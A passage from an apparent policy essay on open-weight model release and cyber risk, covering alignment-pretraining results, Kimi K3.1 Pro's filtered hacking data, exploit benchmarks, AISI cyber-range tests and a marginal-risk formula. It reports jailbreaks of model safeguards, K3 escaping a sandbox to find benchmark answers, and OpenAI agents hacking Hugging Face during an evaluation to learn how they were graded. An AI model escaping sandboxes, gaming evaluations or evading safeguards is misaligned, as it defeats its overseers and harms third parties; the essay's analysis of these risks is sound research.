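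The team's results are encouraging for a company that wants to adapt an open model to its own work without accidentally damaging its safeguards. But the team did not report a test against deliberate attempts to remove those safeguards, so the results don't show how long they would last if someone trained the model on harmful examples.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn how to behave from text about AI in their training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, using the same basic design as *Deep Ignorance*. They removed most text about AI from one model's data. To the data for two others, they added invented articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves well or badly. These made up about 1 percent of the training text.

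The team then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its own successor must choose between making it follow the developers' goals and secretly preserving the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The team had written training documents to match the first group of questions but not the second.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
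|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit lasted through post-training. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The added documents reduced general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

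However, the documents did not have to come early. After post-training, a model that had seen these good examples throughout its earlier training chose badly 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for a model that had seen them only in the last 1 percent of that training. Developers could therefore train an existing model on such documents, but the result weakens the idea that behaviour has to be in place from the beginning.

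Unlike *Safety Pretraining*, this study tested both ordinary later training and a form of deliberate alteration. The models' behaviour hardly changed when the team trained them on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. This counts against the elasticity theory, at least for harmless training. But when the team trained the models on subtly harmful advice in one field, such as medicine or finance, all of them began to behave badly in other areas too. The model with the good examples was not consistently more resistant than the rest.

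These scenarios measure what a model does when it could deceive people or seek power, not whether it helps a criminal. If good behaviour in these scenarios lasted, it would make open models safer for the many people who adapt them honestly, and it might reduce accidents like those in which laboratories' own models broke into other systems. It would do much less to stop someone who wants a harmful model and is willing to train one.

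Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning at any stage, and their models were too weak to carry out long tasks. None of these studies tried the direct experiment, which would be to use reinforcement learning to teach restraint during pretraining and then attack the finished model for as long as a real attacker could.

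## Kimi K3.1 Pro: an open release with hacking material removed from training

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest thing so far to a practical test of the case for open release, because Moonshot removed material on hacking from both the training data and the reinforcement learning to make the model safer to publish. The company also trained a second version the same way but with that material left in, to measure the difference.

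Moonshot launched the model through its apps and API in late October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights were available on Hugging Face.

### Where the hacking ability came from

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as post-training went on, though Moonshot had not set out to build a model that could hack. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises.

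Ordinary programming practice also contributed. Moonshot found that skill at finding software flaws grew even without special training in attacks, according to Antipov (2026) in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (roughly, "Kimi K3.1 Pro learned to break Linux without being asked"). The work overlaps because an attacker and a programmer fixing a flaw both have to find an input the program handles wrongly and work out why.

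K3.1 Pro had a great deal of this practice. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 post-trained with substantially more computing power and with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once.

Moonshot removed the security material from both sources but kept the general exercises in writing and debugging programs. It reports that the released model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These scores suggest that the removal did little damage to ordinary coding, although measuring the damage would require a score for the unfiltered version.

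### A filter that started late

Moonshot did not say it removed any material before mid-training, and K3.1 Pro inherits its pretraining from K3. Unless Moonshot filtered K3's pretraining data, the model had already learned from whatever that data contained about software flaws and how to exploit them. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered data from the start of pretraining.

Filtering late takes much less compute, since the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining. But it probably removes more of the model's practice at hacking than its knowledge of the subject. A model pretrained on thousands of descriptions of buffer overflows still contains that information after the developer deletes exercises on exploiting them. Anyone who wanted to improve the released model's hacking would therefore start with a model that already had the basics.

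The late start also limits what researchers can learn from K3.1 Pro about filtering in general. If the removal had little effect, the reason may be that hacking is too similar to ordinary programming for any filter to separate them, or that this filter was applied too late. Testing which explanation is right would require a model of similar size whose developer had also filtered its pretraining data.

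### The exploit test

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test called xdev-bench-hard. In each task, the model must write an exploit, or working attack, for a real, recently disclosed vulnerability. Antipov's list of affected software includes the core of the Linux operating system, the Exim mail server, the VirGL graphics system, and Node.js and JavaScriptCore, two programs that run JavaScript code.

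For each task, the model receives the program's source code, the finished program and a short hint. It must then make the program run code of the model's choosing, despite the usual protections against such attacks, and retrieve a particular string of text as proof. The model works in an isolated environment and has up to three attempts, with no strict limit on time or on how much text it can write.

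Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores, including one for a rival open model from DeepSeek:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the hacking material left in | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The released model's 81 percent score came from tasks that the testers had prepared, and the model started with a hint and the vulnerable code, as Antipov points out. An attacker usually has to find a flaw first, often without seeing the source code, and then do something useful with the access. The score therefore does not mean that the model could break into 81 percent of programs.

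Moonshot has not published the test, so nobody outside the company can repeat it or check whether the tasks are typical. The test may be small, since all four scores exactly match a test of 21 tasks with 7, 19, 17 and 18 solved. If there were 21, removing the hacking material reduced the number solved by two.

A difference of two tasks could easily be luck. If removing the hacking material had no effect and chance alone divided the six failures between the two versions of K3.1 Pro, the unfiltered version would still finish at least two tasks ahead about one time in three. A test of 42 tasks could give the same percentages and would be somewhat better evidence. But chance can't explain the improvement since K3, which would be from 7 tasks to 17 or 19.

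### A sixth of the gain, or twice as many failures

If the scores are accurate, removing the hacking material eliminated about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 and doubled its failure rate. The unfiltered version scored 90.5 percent, 57.2 points above K3's 33.3 percent. The released model scored 81.0 percent, which is 9.5 points below the unfiltered version but still 47.7 points above K3. It failed on 19 percent of tasks, compared with 9.5 percent for the unfiltered version.

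The first description compares the loss with everything the model had gained, and the second with the few tasks the unfiltered model could not do. When a model solves nearly every task, a small drop in its score means a large proportional increase in its failures. If the score had instead fallen by the same number of points from 50 to 40.5 percent, failures would have risen by only about a fifth.

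Which description matters more depends on the attacker's situation. A company with one exposed flaw of the kind in Moonshot's test would escape twice as often if the attacker used the released model instead of the unfiltered one, which is a real benefit. But suppose the company has two such flaws and the attacker needs only one. If the model's chances on each are independent, the attacker succeeds 96 percent of the time with the released model (1 − 0.19²) and 99 percent of the time with the unfiltered one (1 − 0.095²). For an attacker with several targets or plenty of time, removing the hacking material makes almost no difference.

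Moonshot removed the security material it identified from both stages, but the model still improved by 47.7 points, from solving a third of the tasks to solving four-fifths. Some of that gain may have come from security material the filter missed, or from what K3 had learned in pretraining, but most of it probably came from general training in coding and long tasks. This is a problem for the idea that better training makes a model safer to publish, because ordinary improvements in K3.1 Pro's training added far more hacking ability than the safety measure removed.

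Moonshot might have achieved a larger reduction by filtering more strictly or by also removing some of the debugging exercises. Removing exercises would have made the model worse at the work most customers want it for, and the company never intended to remove all of the model's skill at analysing vulnerabilities.

### Moonshot's reasons for publishing

Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This was a more limited aim than making the model harmless. According to Maier, the company said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

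Removing the hacking material also lowered K3.1 Pro's place among open models. On Moonshot's test, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash by about five points, while the released version finished about five points behind it. A modest reduction was therefore enough to keep K3.1 Pro from setting a record in that comparison, even though it is far better at hacking than its predecessor. Thinking Machines Lab considers it important, but not sufficient, that a release does not advance the frontier of dangerous ability. A standard based on other models can also loosen whenever those models improve.

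Moonshot also argued that open weights help defenders because more organisations can inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that nobody has properly checked. The company wanted this ability to become available gradually. Maier calls the argument serious and openly made, but notes that outsiders cannot check the comparison with closed models because it relies on an internal test.

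Defenders' needs help explain why Moonshot left so much hacking ability in place. Defenders often write an exploit to confirm that a flaw in their own code is serious, so a filter that removed this skill would also have made K3.1 Pro less useful for defence.

Politics may have played a part too. AsiaOne reports that about a week before the launch, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. The proposal gave a Chinese company about to release a capable model worldwide an obvious reason to limit the model's hacking ability.

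### Whether further training restores the ability

Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore the hacking ability Moonshot tried to weaken, and that the company offered no independent evidence that its method has a lasting effect. OpenAI had set a higher standard a year earlier by testing a version of gpt-oss retrained for hacking before it released the model.

Moonshot was well placed to run this kind of test because it had the removed material and a version of the model trained on it. It could have trained the released version on that material until the model solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, then reported how much computing this took. The removal would be little more than an inconvenience if recovery took a few hours on a rented cluster, but if it took months, the removal would deter most attackers who could not afford to train a model of 2.8 trillion weights.

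To restore the model's hacking ability, an outsider would need a substitute for the removed material. Hacking practice challenges are widely available and suit reinforcement learning well. Wallace and colleagues gained little by training gpt-oss on such challenges, but K3.1 Pro is far better at programming and might improve more.

Durability is also less important here than in the biology experiments. The strongly filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked most of the tested knowledge, so an attacker had to restore it first. Without any further training, someone who downloads K3.1 Pro has a model that solved 81 percent of Moonshot's tasks.

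### Independent tests after the release

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3.1 Pro after the weights came out and published its results on 8 December. It used cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to take over from start to finish. These tests are broader than Moonshot's because the model has to find its own way through a network and combine many steps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's closed model from June 2026.

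*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a small corporate network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. On a harder version of the same network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42 to run. These results suggest that the two models are roughly equal at hacking, since there were too few attempts for one extra success to show that K3.1 Pro is better.

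Neither model could take over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, took it over in every completed run. These results support Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro is behind the best closed models.

The release can still do harm even though the model is behind them, because the public did not have free use of those models. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos to monitor requests and block dangerous ones, and Martin reports that in June the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using it. Five months later, anyone with enough hardware could run a model of similar ability without being monitored.

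K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers did not have to alter or trick it. NIST, the American standards agency, likewise reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint British and American evaluation. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that K3.1 Pro almost always refuses direct requests for help with an attack, but that its refusals are easy to get around. The model may accept tasks in a simulated network because it treats them as ordinary security work.

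Hacking skill can also cause trouble when no user asks for an attack. Constantin recalls that in August, K3 escaped from a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. A score on exploit tasks can't show whether K3.1 Pro would do the same.

AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and the institute cautions that a model that succeeds on them may not be able to break into a well-defended network. AISI also didn't have the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro for comparison, so its results can't show how much the removal helped. One indirect clue is that K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released about four months before K3.1 Pro's launch and five months before its weights came out. That is within the lag of four to seven months that AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated in July. If the removal delayed the spread of hacking ability at all,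 the delay was too small to push the lag outside that range.

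## How much does an open release add to attack and to defence?

K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, but the harm from publishing it also depends on what attackers and defenders could have used without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond those alternatives, central to the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that anyone who warns about a release should name a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and show what the release changes.

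A simple formula separates the quantities involved:

net added harm = A × u × L − B

- A is the number of attackers who use the model.
- u is the rise in each attacker's chance of success, compared with the best alternative.
- L is the average loss from one successful attack.
- B is the loss that defenders avert with the model and could not have averted without it.

Suppose that 1,000 attackers use a model, a successful attack costs its victims $10 million, and defenders avert $20 million of losses. These numbers are invented, and only u changes between the rows:

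| Model | u | Loss from added attacks | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1% | $100 million | $80 million of harm |
| Filtered | 0.1% | $10 million | $10 million of benefit |
| Filtered, then retrained by attackers | 0.8% | $80 million | $60 million of harm |

The release breaks even when u equals B / (A × L), which is 0.2 percent. To publish safely, a developer therefore has to keep u below that level after attackers have altered the model.

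The table assumes that filtering does not change B, which is unlikely for hacking because defenders also need to understand attacks. If the filter cut B to $5 million, the filtered model would do $5 million of net harm instead of $10 million of net good. If attackers also restored the missing ability while most defenders kept the standard version, net harm would rise to $75 million, almost as much as with no filter.

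People also have to measure u and B against the same alternatives. A company might say its new model adds little risk because attackers can already download GLM-5.3. But defenders can download GLM-5.3 too, so the company can't count every flaw they find with the new model as a benefit of the release.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Nobody has measured u directly. The closest substitute is comparing the hacking ability of open and closed models, which shows how soon an ability once limited to closed models becomes free to download.

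In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, based on two kinds of tests. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. In a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released seven months before it. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has only a few such networks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

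Other estimates are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis by Alexander Barry for the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that GLM-5.3 matches the scores the best closed models reached six to seven months earlier. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research puts the lag at 5.7 months. Lyptus rates models by how long a human would need for the hacking tasks they can complete. That time grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for the best closed models of early 2026, and since 2024 it has doubled every 5.7 months. Open models can therefore complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

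AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Even if the gap stays the same length, the open models that arrive at the end of it can be more dangerous. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed. AISI's July estimate could not show whether open models would make the same jump as quickly.

The lag also affects how much harm any one release adds. If another company will publish an equally capable model in four months, releasing now adds about four months of attacks. The first open model at a given level of capability therefore matters much more than the second.

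### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, with credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack.

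K3 scored points only for the earlier stages and never reached the last one, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A skilled person might finish an attack that K3 had begun, but someone without that skill would have gained little. K3 did better in the simulated network, where it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

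GLM-5.3 reached the last stage within weeks. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding flaws in Z.ai's own tests, at 84.5 percent against 83.8. It scored much lower at turning flaws into attacks, with 54.4 percent on ExploitBench against Mythos 5's 78.0.

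On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe. They compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the main results:

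| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known V8 flaws | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

The first row works out to 12 and 14 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. On the second test, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero, so even a score of 4 percent showed a new ability for an open model. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 search a popular browser for flaws for a day, and personally spent less than an hour on the work. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer.

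Z.ai's two weeks of extra safety work seem to have accomplished little. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, since GLM-5.3 is a free rival to its own models. The findings about ability are still fairly trustworthy, because CAISI, which has no competing product, and Irregular, an AI security research company, reached similar conclusions. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model.

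Anthropic's comparison of safeguards is less convincing. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but Anthropic chose the techniques and was testing its own product. People had already found at least one way around Anthropic's safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the US government acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after reports that someone had tricked Fable into helping with hacking tasks.

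### From a working exploit to a loss

Epoch AI ran the experiment closest to a real attack. When a software company repairs a flaw, the corrected code often becomes public before the update reaches users. During this interval, which security researchers call the patch gap, an attacker can study the correction to learn what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the published corrections to Mozilla's Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users.

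The model first picked out the security fixes, then reconstructed the flaws and chained them into a web page that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who opened it. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026; roughly, "GLM 5.3 turns fixes into vulnerabilities"), adds that the method worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each. It failed on Chrome, although Epoch spent about $100,000 trying.

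So u varies greatly between targets. That autumn, GLM-5.3 greatly raised the chance of success for an attacker who wanted to break into an up-to-date copy of Firefox but did not know how. The experiment produced no evidence that it raised the same attacker's chance against Chrome.

An exploit is also only one part of an attack. Someone with the Firefox page still has to get victims to open it, find something valuable in their files and profit from it without getting caught. AI can help with those steps too. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) argues that commentators pay too much attention to exploits, because the greater risk comes from attackers using AI at every stage of an intrusion. If so, benchmarks like ExploitBench miss part of u.

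There is less evidence about A, the number of attackers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions show interest in the model, but the hackers may not have used it in an attack. Low prices probably raise A. AISI estimated that a full attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models whose performance they matched or approached.

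Anthropic can count some of the attackers who use its closed models, and its report describes suspected state-backed groups, criminals and people with political motives. Nobody can count the attackers who use private copies of GLM-5.3. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks attackers are unlikely to rely much on closed models, because the companies watch for them and block them. If he is right, figures from closed providers would understate how many attackers use AI.

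The average loss, L, is hard to estimate because a few enormous losses can dominate it. One $1 billion theft costs as much as a hundred of the $10 million attacks in the example. A model might add little to total losses by making ordinary break-ins slightly more common, or it might push losses above every estimate by helping with one exceptional theft.

### Few attacks that anyone has traced to GLM-5.3

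In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence of a wave of serious attacks. One might expect such a wave if GLM-5.3 is nearly as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. Lambert thought a leak would have led to more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. In Lambert's view, people who warned of crippling damage from open models had made a testable prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

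How much a month without reported attacks shows depends on how often investigators can tell which model an attacker used. Suppose a serious attack using GLM-5.3 has only a 5 percent chance of being publicly linked to the model within a month of the model's release. If there had been 20 such attacks, the chance that none would be linked to it is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If there had been 100, it is less than 1 percent. A month without reports would then be good evidence against hundreds of serious attacks, but poor evidence against a couple of dozen.

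The 5 percent is invented, but there are reasons to think the true figure is low. Running a private copy leaves no record with the model's developer, and victims can usually see what an attacker did to their systems but not the software used to plan the attack. Some intruders also stay hidden for months. The most capable attackers need time to build a new model into their tools, so the first month may not be typical.

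In late October, soon after Lambert made the original argument, companies disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, that people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being "nervous" about it. Lambert conceded that "fine" might understate the trouble ahead, since the software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works.

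Black October doesn't settle the question either. A disclosure often means a defender found the flaw first, so a surge in disclosures could be a sign that AI is helping defence. Lambert interprets reports of overworked security teams partly as a sign that the system is working. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals at the end of the month over a suspected theft of billions of dollars, but Lambert does not connect this to any open model and notes that the industry already had a long history of thefts.

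### What defenders gain

The best-documented benefit to a defender comes from the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents broke in during July by uploading a malicious dataset. The company's software ran the attackers' code while processing it. The agents collected passwords and keys from the machine running that software and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts.

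Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct the break-in. Its staff first tried closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

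Hugging Face did not know at the time which model the attackers had used. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified it as one of its own five days after the disclosure. Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that hundreds of OpenAI agents had gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how it was grading them. The public learned which model was responsible because its developer had run it and could check. If the agents had been running on a private copy of an open model, there might have been nobody to come forward.

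In this case a closed model did the damage and an open one helped with the investigation, and advocates of openness cited this in support of their case. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security", according to Fortune. Hugging Face advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

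The incident shows that B is greater than zero, but not that defenders need open models with the most advanced hacking skills. Reading logs is easier than writing exploits, and GLM-5.2 was good enough. GLM-5.3, published a month later, could help defenders further only with tasks that GLM-5.2 could not do. However, a model needs to know a lot about attacks to recognise them in a log, so heavy filtering could have made GLM-5.2 less useful to Hugging Face.

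Defenders can also get much of the benefit without an open release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A provider could similarly approve incident responders in advance, so that its filters do not block their requests. B should count only the benefit that such arrangements would not provide. That may still be a lot, since a small company that discovers a break-in is unlikely to have been approved in advance.

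It is harder to say whether defenders gain more than attackers. Saxe argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. Saxe also argues that AI adds less to what skilled attackers can do, because they can already break into almost any organisation. But Saxe accepts that attackers can make open models more useful by removing their safety training and training them in hacking, and recommends wide, monitored access to closed models. Most of Saxe's points about defenders would apply equally to a closed model that every defender could use.

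How quickly each side can act also matters. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Firefox experiment partly supports both views. Mozilla fixed the vulnerability on 27 October after Epoch reported it, which protected everyone who installed the update. But an attacker with the same model could have used the method on every new version for nearly six weeks.

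*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argues that the balance between attack and defence differs between tools and that people can shape it by how they develop and deploy AI. Shortening the patch gap, for example, would lower u for everyone who has GLM-5.3, whereas a change to the model would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

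### Biology needs a separate calculation

The same formula applies to biological weapons, but A is small, because few people want to cause a pandemic and fewer could come close to causing one, while L could be enormous. If 10 people a year try to use a model for this purpose, the model raises each one's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, and a success would cost $1 trillion, then the expected harm is $1 billion a year. That is far more than in the hacking example, even though it would take about a thousand years on average for one extra attack to succeed.

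With these numbers, ten years without an attack would be about 99 percent likely even if the release was causing $1 billion of expected harm each year, so a clean record is almost no evidence of safety. Lambert's method of waiting to see what happens can work for hacking, where there are many attempts and moderate losses, but it would be reckless for pandemics.

Developers therefore have to estimate u from tests, and there is much less public evidence than for hacking. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards on the American models it used for comparison. This gives some indication of how readily the model answers such questions, but it doesn't measure how much the answers would help a novice in a laboratory. AISI warns against applying its four-to-seven-month gap to anything but hacking.

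B is also likely to be smaller and to come more slowly. Mozilla could repair Firefox within weeks, whereas Amodei expects a biological defence to take years. Open models can speed up medical research, but most of that research does not need the knowledge that a careful filter would remove. Vetted scientists who do need it could get it through a closed model.

Better datasets could therefore do more good here than in hacking. In the example, a filter that cut u to a tenth would avoid $900 million of expected harm a year, with little loss to defenders. As before, someone who can pay to restore the knowledge can undo much of that gain. But if A is only 10 people, and most of them lack the money or skill to retrain a large model, even a modest obstacle might stop several of them.

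### The comparison in 2023, 2025 and 2026

The formula also helps to test the claim that good training would once have made open release safer. Safety training can reduce the harm by at most A × L × u, where u is the rise in attackers' success without that training.

The table shows roughly how u has changed. It is based on the growth rates from Lyptus Research and the assumption that open models have always been 5.7 months behind, so the later figures are extrapolations.

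| Date | Open release | Length of hacking task open models could manage |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Minutes |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | About 45 minutes |
| Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 hours |

In 2023, open models gave attackers little help beyond what they could get from a search engine and some patience. If u was 0.01 percent, and A and L were the same as in the hacking example, a release would have added only $1 million of harm. Even modest benefits to defenders or researchers could have outweighed that. So open release may well have been the safer choice in 2023, as Seger and colleagues thought at the time. But training was only a small part of the reason, because even perfect training would have prevented at most that $1 million of harm, and Llama 2's public base version had no safety tuning.

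OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 because even the altered version was too weak to add much danger, so the decision did not depend on trained restraint either.

By autumn 2026, u was no longer negligible. An open model could turn published patches into attacks on a major browser for $1,000, so there was now a lot of harm for good training to prevent. At a u of 1 percent, good training could save up to $100 million in the example. But simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards, and K3.1 Pro could still solve four-fifths of its exploit tasks despite Moonshot's filter. The claim that good training makes open release safer is therefore weakest for this period, when it matters most.

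That does not prove that publishing either model did more harm than good, because B had grown as well. K3.1 Pro's release probably changed less than GLM-5.3's, since attackers and defenders had already had GLM-5.3 for about ten weeks. Anyone who had not patched the flaws that GLM-5.3 could exploit was already exposed when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

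## Release rules that depend on how a model was trained and tested

GLM-5.3 was already available to download when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. One developer might treat that as permission to publish a similar model, while another might object that a rival's release doesn't make a dangerous model safer. Developers and governments have used or proposed at least five release rules, which differ mainly in what a developer must compare a new model with, and therefore in how much good training affects the decision to release it.

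| Rule | Publish when | What good training contributes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default publication | Nobody has shown a strong reason not to | It is welcome but optional | Proof of harm, from whoever wants a restriction |
| Closed-frontier rule | The model is less dangerous than the best closed models | Filtering can hold the model back | The same tests on both |
| Open-baseline rule | The model adds no material risk beyond existing open models | Filtering can bring dangerous ability down to the baseline | Altered copies of the model and its rivals |
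| Fixed-limit rule | The model stays below a set danger level after alteration | It can decide the matter, if it survives alteration | Attacks by skilled, well-funded testers |
| Staged access | Each stage has produced evidence that supports the next | Developers can retrain the model between stages | Outside tests and records of real use |

### Default publication and the closed-frontier rule

Brooks proposes a form of default publication, in which the law permits open models unless good evidence supports a restriction. This suits the many small models that could do little damage however badly they were trained. Even *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies its requirements only to open models near the frontier, to avoid burdening the rest. For a highly capable model, though, the evidence may come too late. Much of the proof that a release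 was dangerous would come from attacks (in biology, the first convincing proof could be a pandemic), and by then people would have copied the weights.

Moonshot followed a version of the closed-frontier rule when it filtered K3.1 Pro to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability. The rule gives developers a reason to filter only as much as they need to stay behind the best closed models. It also counts an ability as already available if a closed model has it, even if that model's developer screens requests and restricts access. The limit rises whenever a closed laboratory improves on the best models, whether or not defenses have improved.

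Tse and colleagues use the same comparison more cautiously, to decide how much scrutiny an open model needs. One that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only light checks. This is a sensible way to ration expert testers, but it doesn't determine whether a tested model is safe enough to publish.

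### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab applied the open-baseline rule to Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that it published on 15 July 2026, and to the smaller Inkling-Small about two weeks later. Because neither was among the most capable models of its time, the lab mainly considered whether publishing them would add material risk beyond what existing open models already posed. It also considered whether Inkling could make harmful abilities easier to use because it handles images and sound or because it is easy to customise and run.

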